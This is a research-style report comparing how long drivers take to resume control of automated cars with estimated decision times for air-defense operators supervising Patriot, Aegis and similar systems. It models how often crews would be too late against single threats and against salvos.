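Zhang and colleagues pooled the results of 129 experiments in a 2019 meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues report that the mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

One set of data from public roads gives much shorter times. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers, and their average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That is close to the fastest manufacturer's average, so the faster manufacturers probably supplied most of the cases. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they would have had less to do to take over than someone looking up from a phone. When Eriksson and Stanton timed drivers on real roads in 2017, the average was about 3 seconds, similar to the simulator results.

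Traffic, warnings and other tasks typically change the average takeover time by a second or less. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning and 1.88 seconds to one combined with vibration. The evidence on age is mixed. Körber's older drivers were no slower than the young ones, but in a study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger drivers.

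*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, suggests that the type of hazard affects how drivers take over more than what else they are doing. Participants took over for either a pedestrian or a crash on the road ahead while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. Their maneuvers were longer and more variable for pedestrians, and the extra tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. However, in a 2015 study by Miller and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport, 27% of people who only supervised the car showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who read or watched videos.

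Anyone deciding how much warning to give needs to know how long slow drivers take, as well as average ones. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most people respond within a few seconds but a minority take far longer.

The Department for Transport's simulator study, run at University College London and Loughborough University, analyzed 87 people in a car that drove itself along a motorway while they played a phone game, watched a film, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. After 2 to 4 minutes the car asked them to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", and they had up to 30 seconds. The average time was between 3 and 5.3 seconds for every activity, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds, the longest from someone who had been reading a magazine. Even among people with no other activity, a few took as long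 as 15 seconds.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many drivers are slow. Londoners playing the phone game had a mean takeover time of 4.58 seconds and a median of 3.74, counting only the time to their first input. A lognormal curve, a standard right-skewed shape, with that mean and median has a standard deviation of 3.2 seconds, almost exactly what the researchers measured. On that curve, about 6% of drivers need more than 10 seconds, and a designer would have to allow nearly 11 seconds to give 95% of drivers enough time for that first input.

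### Working out what the traffic is doing

In a 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene that they have not been watching. They recruited 34 people aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university and showed each one 24 animated clips, as seen from a car in the middle lane of a three-lane highway. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants marked on a map of the road where the other cars had been at the last moment, and whether each was moving faster than, slower than or at the same speed as their own car.

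The researchers compared the map with the true scene. They counted the cars the participant had missed or invented, measured how far the placed cars were from the real ones, and scored the errors in relative speed. Some scenes are harder than others, so two groups of participants saw clips of each scene that differed in length but had the same ending. The group with the longer clip did better on the number of cars in 21 of the 24 scenes, on their positions in 20, and on their speeds in 23.

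The benefit of extra time depended on what people had to judge. Participants needed only about 3 seconds to learn which lane each car was in. Their errors in counting the cars no longer fell measurably after 7 seconds, and their errors in judging the cars' positions no longer did after 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still better with 20-second clips than with 12-second ones. Because 20 seconds was the longest clip, the experiment could not find the point at which these judgments stop improving.

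The participants' eye movements suggest a reason. For the first few seconds, people divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked at the mirrors less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that people first find out where the cars are and then follow individual cars, because they must watch a car for a while to judge its speed. Endsley's third level of situation awareness, projecting what will happen next, depends on knowing those speeds. A driver who knows where every car is may therefore still not know whether the gap in the next lane is opening or closing.

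Lu and colleagues think these times may be too short for real driving, because the participants were alert students with good spatial skills who had no other task, knew that a test was coming, and saw cars that never changed lane or speed. The times could also be too long, because people tend to forget where cars were while placing them on a map, so some of the errors are due to the test as much as to the viewing time. Drivers also don't need to know exactly where every car is, especially those far ahead or behind.

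Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Those who felt short of time or found the task difficult did not make measurably more errors than the others. This matters for any system that, like the British study, lets people decide when they are ready. In a pilot for the 2017 experiment, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time was 3 seconds.

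Other researchers have tested drivers' understanding of the road by checking whether they look at places where a danger could appear, such as a spot from which a pedestrian might step out. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) kept drivers busy with a task inside the car for more than a minute and told them not to look at the road. The drivers then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. A comparison group that drove the whole way detected nearly 40% more hazards than the group with 4 seconds. Drivers who had been looking away needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as the comparison group.

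Vlakveld and colleagues reached a similar result in 2018 with 50 people who played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. The car asked them to take over as it approached each of eight hidden hazards. Those with 4 seconds' warning looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%. Drivers can look at a hazard without understanding it, so both experiments may overstate how much the drivers understood.

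### Acting before understanding

Drivers make their first deliberate input after about 3 seconds on average, but they need at least 7 seconds to know what is around them and at least 20 to judge how it is moving. In between, they can steer and brake without knowing whether they are doing the right thing. This matters more when a person has to understand more of the situation to choose correctly.

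Lu and colleagues added a hazard to the clips in their 2020 follow-up. They thought it might help people remember a scene by giving it meaning, much as expert chess players remember positions from real games better than random ones. The hazard might also take up all their attention, as a robber's gun can keep a witness from noticing anything else. In the hazard clips, a car ahead braked to a standstill in the participant's lane. By the end, the participant's car was about 20 meters from it and traveling at 100 kilometers an hour, too close for braking alone to prevent a crash. The 32 participants had 5 seconds to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake, or leave the car to drive itself. They then rebuilt the scene on a map.

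The hazard made little difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene, except after 1-second clips. At the end of those clips, only 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48% when there was none.

Choosing the right action was harder. With clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants were right about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80% of the time when there was one. Longer clips did not help much with hazards, presumably because participants could not see which lanes were blocked until near the end. Many of their mistakes were cautious. When they could have swerved to safety, about a fifth of the answers were to brake in their lane, which would at least have softened the crash. When only one side was open, they chose the wrong side in 4 of 256 trials.

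Understanding the scene was only weakly linked to choosing correctly. Participants who placed the cars more accurately did not make better decisions, although those who judged speeds more accurately did. Some people also acted correctly without being able to report the reason. In scenes where a car blocked the left lane and the correct response was to swerve right, 31% of those who did so then left that car off the map. They may have noticed the car without remembering it well enough to place it, or they may have followed a habit. Some would have chosen correctly by luck.

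These results weaken any claim that a driver needs 20 seconds before doing anything useful. Drivers can often avoid a crash by reacting to one or two nearby cars, and when they know only that something is wrong, braking is usually a reasonable response. But for the same reasons, a quick and even correct action is poor evidence that the driver understood the situation. Lu and colleagues recommend automating such decisions where possible, because people under time pressure got too many of them wrong.

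The Department for Transport study found the same gap in a more ordinary setting. Only 12% of the Londoners who had been playing the phone game put it away completely when they took over. Only 16% of those watching a film stopped it, and some drove off with it still running. People reading a magazine put it down more than 90% of the time. Few participants in any condition checked their mirrors. Half of the film watchers in London took over within 3.47 seconds, but according to the study, a faster takeover is not necessarily better, because the person may still be occupied with something else.

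At Loughborough, 83% of the phone players put the game away. A difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. In London, people took control by moving the wheel or a pedal, whereas at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher handed over control. Saying it aloud may have prompted them to finish what they were doing. The Loughborough study also had only 24 participants and used a different simulator, so this is a guess worth testing.

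### How much time to allow

Driving remains unsteady after the driver's first input. Lu and colleagues cite simulator studies by Merat and colleagues and by Desmond and colleagues suggesting that drivers may need up to 20 or even 40 seconds to fully stabilize the car. In Gold's experiment, drivers braked and steered more abruptly when an obstacle was 5 seconds away than when it was 7. Mok and colleagues found in 2015 that only a few people could get through a hazardous situation safely with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

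According to Liang and colleagues, more warning helps drivers only up to a point. Outcomes are poor when drivers have less time than they need to take over, improve as the time allowed grows beyond that, and then gradually decline. Drivers who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues based this curve on their reading of the literature. They have not fitted it to data, and they call for experiments to test it. Their "outcome" combines safety, comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high when the time budget is long. The falling side of the curve therefore does not mean that a driver with 30 seconds is more likely to crash than one with 10. Yin and Pan found that older drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one, so not everyone dislikes long warnings.

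Zhang's meta-analysis found that drivers generally take over more slowly when they have longer to do it. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available, 2.98 when they had 7, 3.47 when they had 11 and 3.08 when they had 15. The researchers recommended giving drivers 15 seconds. A takeover time measured under pressure, such as the 2.07 seconds, is therefore how fast people can act when they must, not how long they need.

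Liang and colleagues estimated how much extra time drivers need by taking ten studies that recommended a time budget and subtracting the takeover time each had measured. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average extra time was 6.00, for a total budget of about 8.7 seconds. But in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested, so the 6 seconds partly reflects the researchers' choice of what to test. Li and colleagues tested extra time more directly in 2021, comparing 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and found that drivers needed at least 4 to keep collisions within a preset limit.

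The 8.7 seconds is close to the 8 seconds that drivers needed in Samuel's experiment to notice hidden hazards, and within the 7 to 12 seconds that people needed to locate the surrounding cars. The United Nations limit of 10 seconds is slightly longer. It would give an average driver enough time to locate the other cars but not to judge their speeds well, and by the estimate above, about one in sixteen drivers playing on a phone would not yet have touched the controls.

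## Whether the driving results apply to a weapon operator

A driver who takes back control of a car can see the road, has a wheel and pedals, and consults nobody, while a weapon operator has symbols on a display, a few switches, and usually a crew and a chain of command. Some of these differences should make the operator faster than a driver, and others slower. Military researchers have studied operators' mistakes more than their response times, so it is easier to explain why an operator might be late than to estimate how late.

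### What an operator has that a driver lacks

Unlike a driver who has to stop watching a film and find the wheel, an operator on watch is already doing much of what taking over requires. The closest match in the car data is probably the manufacturers' test drivers, who took a little over a second on average to make their first input, compared with nearly 3 seconds across the pooled experiments. An operator may also need only one command to approve or veto an engagement while the computers continue aiming and steering, whereas a driver has to keep steering after the first movement.

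Training should help too, because experienced people recognize situations instead of analyzing them. The U.S. Navy studied this in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, which it started after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly et al., 1996) cites an analysis of warship captains and their tactical action officers, who direct the ship's weapons. When these pairs assessed a situation, 87% of the information they exchanged served to match events to ones they had met before. When they chose what to do, they picked a known tactic that fit the rules of engagement 94% of the time. Recognition is much quicker than comparing options one by one, but it works only if the situation is what it appears to be, and an operator has to overrule the computer mainly when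 a track looks like something it isn't.

A driver works alone, while a Patriot control station has a crew of three: an officer, an assistant who shares the weapon controls, and a communications operator. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Most did not think identifying tracks was a problem as long as the crew followed procedure, and some pointed out that under the procedure no soldier identifies a track alone. One person can look for a flight plan while another calls the aircraft, but the crew must spend time telling each other what they have found. The soldiers also thought one of them would inevitably have to do a second person's job at times, and the crew then loses part of its advantage over a lone driver.

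Advance warning probably helps most. A crew that expects an attack is already at its consoles and may have agreed on what to do about a missile from a particular direction. Drivers in the experiments usually learned about the hazard only when the car signaled them to take over.

### Identifying a track

An operator who sees only a symbol has to infer what it stands for from numbers, which can be similar for threatening and harmless aircraft. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that a crew with complete data would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft's identity and intentions. Two or three are not enough. Crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many harmless aircraft fly between the two. A low aircraft that slows down may be taking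 aim or may have an innocent reason. Threatening and harmless aircraft can also carry the same kinds of radar.

The crew also needs to know how the readings are changing, not just their current values. An operator who turns to an unfamiliar track probably has the same difficulty as the viewers of Lu's traffic clips, who needed the most time to judge speeds. A display that plots the track's history would let the operator see at once whether an aircraft had been climbing or descending.

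The crew can try to make a pilot reveal his intent by calling him on the radio, pointing a fire-control radar at him, firing a flare, or turning the ship to see whether he turns to follow it. Each takes time because the crew has to wait for a reaction. A pilot who doesn't answer may be hostile, may want to harass the ship, or may have no radio that can receive the warning. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, report that only one of the ten teams they observed in a simulator tried turning the ship, although doing so would have produced critical evidence.

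The rules of engagement can also make a crew wait. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes a rule requiring a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before warning it. In narrow waters like the Persian Gulf, the aircraft is often close enough to release a weapon before it leaves that airspace. Relatively inexperienced officers often mishandled this situation in training. An operator may also need a superior's consent, as Lt. Shavit did, whereas a driver can brake without asking anyone.

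### Navy teams in a simulated combat center

Hutchins and Kowalski tested ten teams in a laboratory copy of an Aegis cruiser's combat information center, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat. Each team had about an hour's training on the equipment and then faced three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, where a crew may have 120 to 180 ordinary ships and aircraft on its displays at once. In each scenario, one or more aircraft of uncertain origin approached and did not respond to warnings. The researchers gave the scenarios no definite ending, because real encounters often end with the aircraft flying away. They judged the teams on how the teams reached their decisions.

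Observers counted 148 errors, or about 15 per team. The most common, with 33 cases, was losing the tactical picture, the overall sense of where the tracks were and which mattered. More than half of these losses came from a single scenario, which suggests that the difficulty of the situation mattered at least as much as the ability of the team. In 21 cases, nobody acted on a teammate's report. In 15, the team was slow to detect or respond to a track it should have been watching, and in 11 it failed to inform higher authority.

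Some of these errors would make a quick takeover useless. In one scenario, team members repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile, even when giving orders. Morrison and colleagues describe similar slips in earlier tests, in which people recalled track 7003 as 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as a climbing one. An operator who vetoes the wrong engagement within two seconds has a good takeover time but has made things worse. A driver can't make the equivalent mistake, because a driver controls only one car.

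Hutchins and Kowalski reported pilot sessions and drew cautious conclusions from them. The teams improved from one scenario to the next as they got used to the workstations, and the researchers attributed some of the errors to the artificial setting. A crew that had served together on its own ship would probably have made fewer errors. But the scenarios also didn't involve real fear, and each session lasted about four hours rather than weeks.

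Morrison and colleagues then tested whether a better display would help. Eight expert teams, each centered on a captain and a tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with the Navy's existing displays and two with a prototype added, for 32 runs. The prototype ranked the most urgent tracks, drew each track's past movements, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of it. The designers deliberately left the decisions to people. Five independent experts had identified the critical tracks, and the researchers paused the runs at set points to ask the teams which tracks concerned them.

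With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks in the early and middle parts of the scenario and were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time. They did no better late in the scenario, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. The prototype also reduced how often teams passed each other sensor data. Even so, about 20% of what the teams said was an attempt to clarify something, such as where a track was or whether it had answered a warning.

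The display may therefore be part of the reason for a slow response, and a takeover time measured on one console may not hold for another. The experiment did not show which part of the prototype helped. Its tracks were mostly aircraft and ships whose intentions were in doubt, whereas a crew facing a supersonic missile has less to find out and less time to do it.

### Relying on the computer's advice

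In the Navy experiments, people had to reach their own assessments, whereas a Patriot or Aegis crew in semi-automatic mode starts from the computer's assessment. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how operators choose between missiles, using a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that can be redirected in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator had to choose which of the missiles already in the air to send. The researchers gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and a test on reading the display, which six other students failed. They then compared two paper mock-ups of the display, one showing only the data on each missile and the other also highlighting suggested answers. They were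 interested in both the speed and the correctness of the choices.

They concluded that more automation does not necessarily improve the operator's performance and that the highlighted answers could cause automation bias. They advised keeping automation of this decision to a minimum. Students choosing from sheets of paper are a weak substitute for a missile crew, but Cummings and Guerlain's explanation doesn't depend on who is choosing. A person who works out an answer learns in stages, finding out, for example, which missiles have enough fuel and what else may need them later. A person who only reviews a finished answer can skip those stages and may never learn the fact that would have shown it to be wrong.

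Time pressure may make this worse. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had people plan missile strikes with a computer's help. Under time pressure, the planners used the automation significantly more often, though their overall approach to the problem did not change measurably.

Other experiments have examined what happens when the automation fails outright. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then withdrew it. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following it. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that higher degrees of automation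 improved routine performance but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information and began selecting actions. Patriot and Aegis both select actions even in semi-automatic mode.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory review, applies this kind of research to air defense. Gun crews once found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Operators of later systems watch a computer that engages several targets at once, adjust its settings, and step in when something abnormal happens. The review's evidence that such operators are slow to "jump into the loop" comes from a 1984 U.S. Office of Technology Assessment report on factory automation. It therefore supports the claim that air defense operators would be slow to take over,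 but it doesn't show how slow.

Two other findings in the review count against the advantages of a skilled crew. Crew members interact less when a system is automated, so they may coordinate poorly when they suddenly need to. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that the more reliable an automated aid is, the more harm it does when it is wrong. A Patriot crew has little reason to check the next track if the system has been right a thousand times.

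Crews also lose alertness on long watches. Hawley and colleagues cite research finding that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Patriot operators in a war zone typically serve for 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to Drzymala and colleagues. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because operators can write entries without thinking about what they mean. The Army also finds it hard to train people to stay alert, because they rarely stand such long watches before they deploy. Experienced soldiers in the interviews linked these long watches to a growing tendency to go along with the computer.

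### What Patriot crews worry about

Drzymala and colleagues gave each soldier cards naming eight problems and asked them to rank the problems by how much each could damage a mission, with 8 as the worst. The researchers used the rankings of 26 of the 29 people they interviewed.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information | 5.6 |
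| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two jobs at once | 2.8 |

The low score for automation bias is surprising, given the experiments. The soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily in training that they would not just go along with the computer on a decision to fire. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own attention, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. The warrant officers, who are the Army's technical specialists on the system, were more worried about automation bias than the other soldiers, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

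The rankings also only compare the problems with one another, so a problem with a low score may still be harmful. In the interviews, soldiers connected automation bias to the top-ranked problem. An operator who doesn't know how a faulty radar component or enemy interference changes the display can't tell when it is wrong, and so accepts bad recommendations. More time would not help much. Many soldiers said they had learned how the system works mostly by studying it themselves while deployed.

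The soldiers also described what slows a crew down. An operator who cannot decide what a track is may stare at it for too long and neglect the others. Losing the main communications link forces the crew to use slower methods of identifying aircraft. Several tracks, a system fault and a new order may arrive together, and dealing with each one delays the rest. These are opinions rather than measured times, so they can't show how long the delays last.

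### How long each act probably takes

None of these studies timed a takeover on a live air defense console. A lack of facilities may be part of the reason. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, noted that few were suitable for experiments on the role of operators in such systems, so his team was building a simulator on an ordinary personal computer. Any estimate for a weapon operator therefore has to combine measurements from cars, officers' accounts of real engagements, and guesswork, so all the figures in the table below are inferences.

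| Act | The command alone | An alert crew that checks the track | A doubtful track or a quiet watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 1–3 s | 10–20 s | 20–60 s |
| Vetoing | 1–3 s | 5–15 s after someone else raises the alarm | 15 s or more, possibly never |
| Reclassifying a track | 3–5 s | 15–30 s | One minute to several |
| Engaging by hand | 5–10 s | 10–30 s | 30–90 s |

The times for the command alone have the best support, because researchers have measured how soon people act on a signal. An operator with eyes on the display should take 1 to 3 seconds, about as fast as the test drivers and no slower than the average driver in a simulator. That leaves no time to check anything. Reclassifying a track and engaging by hand take more entries, and the extra seconds for those are assumptions.

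The figures for an alert crew come mostly from the Red Sea captains' 9 to 20 seconds and the 14 seconds of Lt. Kisilov's Iron Dome launch. The captains' figures may be the time available rather than the time taken, so a crew that had been following the track could approve an engagement in less than 10 seconds. Their figures also include choosing a weapon, so a prepared crew may not need much longer to engage by hand than to give an approval.

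The longer times are mostly due to waiting for higher approval and to operators who have not been following the situation. Lt. Shavit's 10 to 45 seconds covers a decision that needs higher approval. An operator on a quiet watch would probably also need at least the 7 to 12 seconds that people took to locate the cars in traffic clips. Together these come to roughly 20 to 60 seconds for an approval. Choosing a target and a launcher by hand would add perhaps 10 to 30 seconds more.

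A veto is quickest when a warning comes from outside the control station. A radio call that a friendly aircraft is in danger might take 3 seconds to hear, 2 to 10 seconds to match to a symbol, and 1 to 3 seconds to act on. Without such a call, the operator has to find a reason to doubt the computer's hostile label. Distracted drivers needed at least 8 seconds before they could spot hazards normally, and they had a visible road to search. Fifteen seconds is therefore an optimistic estimate for an unprompted veto, and there is no reliable upper limit because the operator may never doubt the label.

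How long it takes to reclassify an aircraft depends on where the evidence of its identity comes from. If a neighboring unit can confirm that the aircraft is friendly, a radio exchange might take 10 to 25 seconds. If nobody knows, the crew may have to send an aircraft to look, or wait to see how the pilot reacts to a warning, and either can take minutes.

These are typical times, and some crews will take much longer. In the British car study, the slowest 5% of drivers playing a phone game needed nearly three times as long as the median driver. If missile crews varied as much, an approval that typically took 15 seconds would take the slowest 5% of crews about 43 seconds or more. Missile crews probably vary less than these drivers, because they are trained and a colleague can prompt someone who hesitates, but there are no public measurements of how much less.

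## Comparing the two times for single threats and for salvos

An alert crew that checks a track before acting probably needs 5 to 30 seconds, and the decision windows calculated earlier run from zero to nearly a minute. The table below compares the two. An act is feasible if the window is longer than the crew's slowest estimated time, marginal if the window falls within the estimated range, and infeasible if the window is shorter than the fastest estimated time. The earlier estimates are 10 to 20 seconds to approve, 5 to 15 to veto once somebody has raised the alarm, 15 to 30 to reclassify, and 10 to 30 to engage by hand.

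In automatic mode, operators can veto a shot while the system prepares to fire, which is assumed here to take 8 seconds for missiles and 3 seconds for guns. Patriot crews can also veto it during the interceptor's flight.

The last row is a new example. It assumes a drone flying at 50 meters per second, a radar that tracks it from 10 kilometers, and a gun that must hit it 2 kilometers away and can't reach much farther. The window is then about 155 seconds. The operator has just as long to veto, because the gun can't hit the drone until it comes within range.

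| System and threat | Window to approve | Approve | Veto in automatic mode | Reclassify | Engage by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, sea-skimming missile just below the speed of sound | 57 s | Feasible: over 30 s to spare | Marginal: about 8 s before launch | Feasible if another unit knows the identity | Feasible: over 20 s to spare |
| Aegis, supersonic sea-skimming missile | 10 s | Marginal: fastest crews only | Marginal: about 8 s | Infeasible: needs at least 15 s | Marginal: fastest crews only |
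| Aegis, anti-ship ballistic missile | 9–20 s | Marginal: may take the whole window | Marginal: about 8 s | Marginal: fits only the longer windows | Marginal: fits only the longer windows |
| Patriot, ballistic missile | 30–38 s | Feasible: at least 10 s to spare | Feasible: about 19 s, counting an abort in flight | Marginal: may take 30 s | Marginal: may take 30 s |
| Patriot, anti-radiation missile released at 25 km | 6 s | Infeasible: no time to check | Marginal: about 15 s, counting an abort in flight | Infeasible: needs at least 15 s | Infeasible: needs at least 10 s |
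| Phalanx, missile just below the speed of sound | 9 s | Infeasible by a second | Infeasible: 3 s, and shells can't be recalled | Infeasible: needs at least 15 s | Infeasible by a second |
| Phalanx, supersonic missile | 0 s | Infeasible: no window | Infeasible: 3 s | Infeasible: no window | Infeasible: no window |
| Counter-rocket gun, mortar bomb from 2 km | 14 s | Marginal: enough for a quick check | Infeasible: 3 s | Infeasible by a second | Marginal: the computer must still aim |
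| Iron Dome, rocket from 4 km | 3 s | Infeasible: no time to check | Infeasible: a few seconds at most | Infeasible: needs at least 15 s | Infeasible: needs at least 10 s |
| Gun, slow drone seen at 10 km | 155 s | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |

Some cells are infeasible by only a second, and the assumptions behind them could easily be wrong by more than that. The approval times also include a check by the operator. The command alone takes 1 to 3 seconds, so an operator who approves without checking could keep up in every row except the supersonic missile against Phalanx.

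Without a warning from outside the control station, a veto probably takes 15 seconds or more. That would make a veto doubtful in the Patriot rows and infeasible in every other row except the drone's.

In the top row, the crew of an Aegis ship has 57 seconds to approve a shot at a missile, but about 8 seconds to stop an automatic shot at the same missile. Switching to automatic mode therefore reduces a crew's time most against slow threats, which are the ones the crew could have handled itself.

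### Why averages mislead

A table of typical times hides how often a crew would be late. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. The share of operators who finish within a window W is then

P = Φ( ln(W/m) / s )

where m is the median time, s is the spread of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Let s be 0.5, which is an assumption.

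The medians come from the traffic-clip experiment, where participants took 7 seconds to grasp the layout of a scene and 20 seconds to judge how the other cars were moving. With a median m of 7 seconds and a window W of 10 seconds, W/m is 1.43. Its natural logarithm is 0.357, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.71. About 76% of a bell curve lies below that point, so that share of operators grasps the layout in time. Nearly one in four is too late, even though the mean time is 7.9 seconds. In a 5-second window, only 25% grasp the layout in time.

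When the median time to judge motion is 20 seconds, 8% of operators can do it within 10 seconds, and 98% can do it within the 57 seconds that the slower sea-skimming missile allows.

| Task and window | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.5 | Spread 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (median 7 s), 5 s window | 13% | 25% | 30% |
| Layout (median 7 s), 10 s window | 88% | 76% | 71% |
| Motion (median 20 s), 10 s window | 1% | 8% | 14% |
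| Motion (median 20 s), 57 s window | Over 99% | 98% | 95% |

The British car study implies a spread of 0.64 for drivers playing a phone game. A wider spread means more very fast people and more very slow ones, so more operators are late when the window is longer than the median and fewer are late when it is shorter.

Changes in the median or the window matter more than changes in the spread. With a median of 7 seconds, 76% of operators would grasp the layout within a 10-second window. If the median were 10 seconds, only half would. If the median stayed at 7 seconds but radar clutter cut the window to 3, as in the earlier example of the fast sea-skimming missile, about 5% would. For 95% of operators to finish, a designer would have to allow about 16 seconds for the layout and 46 for motion.

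The medians are the weakest part of this example, because the 7 and 20 seconds are clip lengths at which a group's errors had stopped falling or were still falling, not the times individuals took to finish.

A second operator helps if either person's answer is enough. If two operators examine the same track independently, the chance that at least one grasps the layout within 5 seconds rises from 25% to 44%, and within 10 seconds from 76% to 94%. But two people looking at the same display are not really independent, and the one who finishes first has to tell the other.

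### Twelve tracks and one operator

All of this assumes a single threat. In a salvo, many threats arrive close together and their windows overlap, so the operator has to divide the available time among them.

In *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, a U.S. Air Force article by White, a Patriot officer said that operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. If examining one track takes 4 seconds, an assumed figure, one operator can examine seven tracks in that time. If a salvo produces 12 tracks at once, five would go unexamined, and if it produces 30, 23 would.

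Four seconds per track is an optimistic assumption. On the log-normal curve with a median of 7 seconds, only 13% of people would grasp the layout of a scene that fast. At 7 seconds per track the operator can examine four tracks, and at 15 seconds, the middle of the range for a checked approval, only two. A difficult track also delays the tracks behind it. If one track takes 12 seconds and the rest take 4, the operator can examine five in all.

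Whether the operator can keep up depends on the timing of the salvo as well as its size. If the same twelve missiles come into view evenly over 20 seconds, and each leaves a 30-second window, the operator can just check them all in time, because the last check ends at 48 seconds and the last window closes at 50. An attacker who wants to overload the operator therefore needs the missiles to arrive almost together.

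A crew that can't examine every track has four ways to cope.

If twelve tracks rise from the same area at the speed of a ballistic missile, an officer can approve the engagement of all twelve with one command. This takes hardly longer than approving one, and it is sensible when the tracks are alike. But the officer gives up the chance to notice that one of them is different, for example because it is an aircraft crossing behind the missiles.

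An operator can veto individual tracks and let the system engage the rest, which is called veto by exception. If three of the twelve tracks look odd, examining them takes 12 seconds. This works only if the misidentified track looks odd, and a friendly aircraft that the computer has labeled hostile may look like all the others. An operator who examined seven of the twelve at random would have a 58% chance of checking the misidentified one.

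More operators can share the tracks. Two people taking 4 seconds per track could examine fourteen between them, enough for this salvo, if they didn't have to talk to each other. But they can't split the tracks and also double-check each other's, so adding people improves either coverage or accuracy.

The crew can instead switch to automatic mode, where only the machine's limit applies. The Greek news site Flash reports in *Ελληνικοί Patriot* that a Patriot unit can engage nine targets at once. Automatic mode would still leave three of the twelve targets waiting, though a computer can move on to them as soon as an engagement ends.

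### Barrages from 2024 to 2026

Iranian barrages against Israel and the Gulf states have often been much larger than seven missiles. In the October 2024 attack, one salvo from near Tabriz contained 15, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) reports that Iran fired about 40 missiles per barrage at Israel at the start of the June 2025 war, but only a handful per barrage within days. JINSA, an American think tank that tracked the launches, counted 11 missiles in three waves during the afternoon and evening of June 17 and 30 in two waves on June 18 in *Operation Rising Lion* (2025). At 4 seconds a track, one operator could have examined an average wave on June 17 but not on June 18.

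The war that began on February 28, 2026 opened with a salvo of roughly 30 missiles and a second wave 18 minutes later, according to TRT World. The Jerusalem Post reported that perhaps 150 missiles were fired at Israel that day, in around ten salvos of roughly 12 to 24 each. It also reported that some rounds in June 2025 had involved up to 200 missiles, far more than the Institute's figure of 40 per barrage, but it may have been counting several waves as one round.

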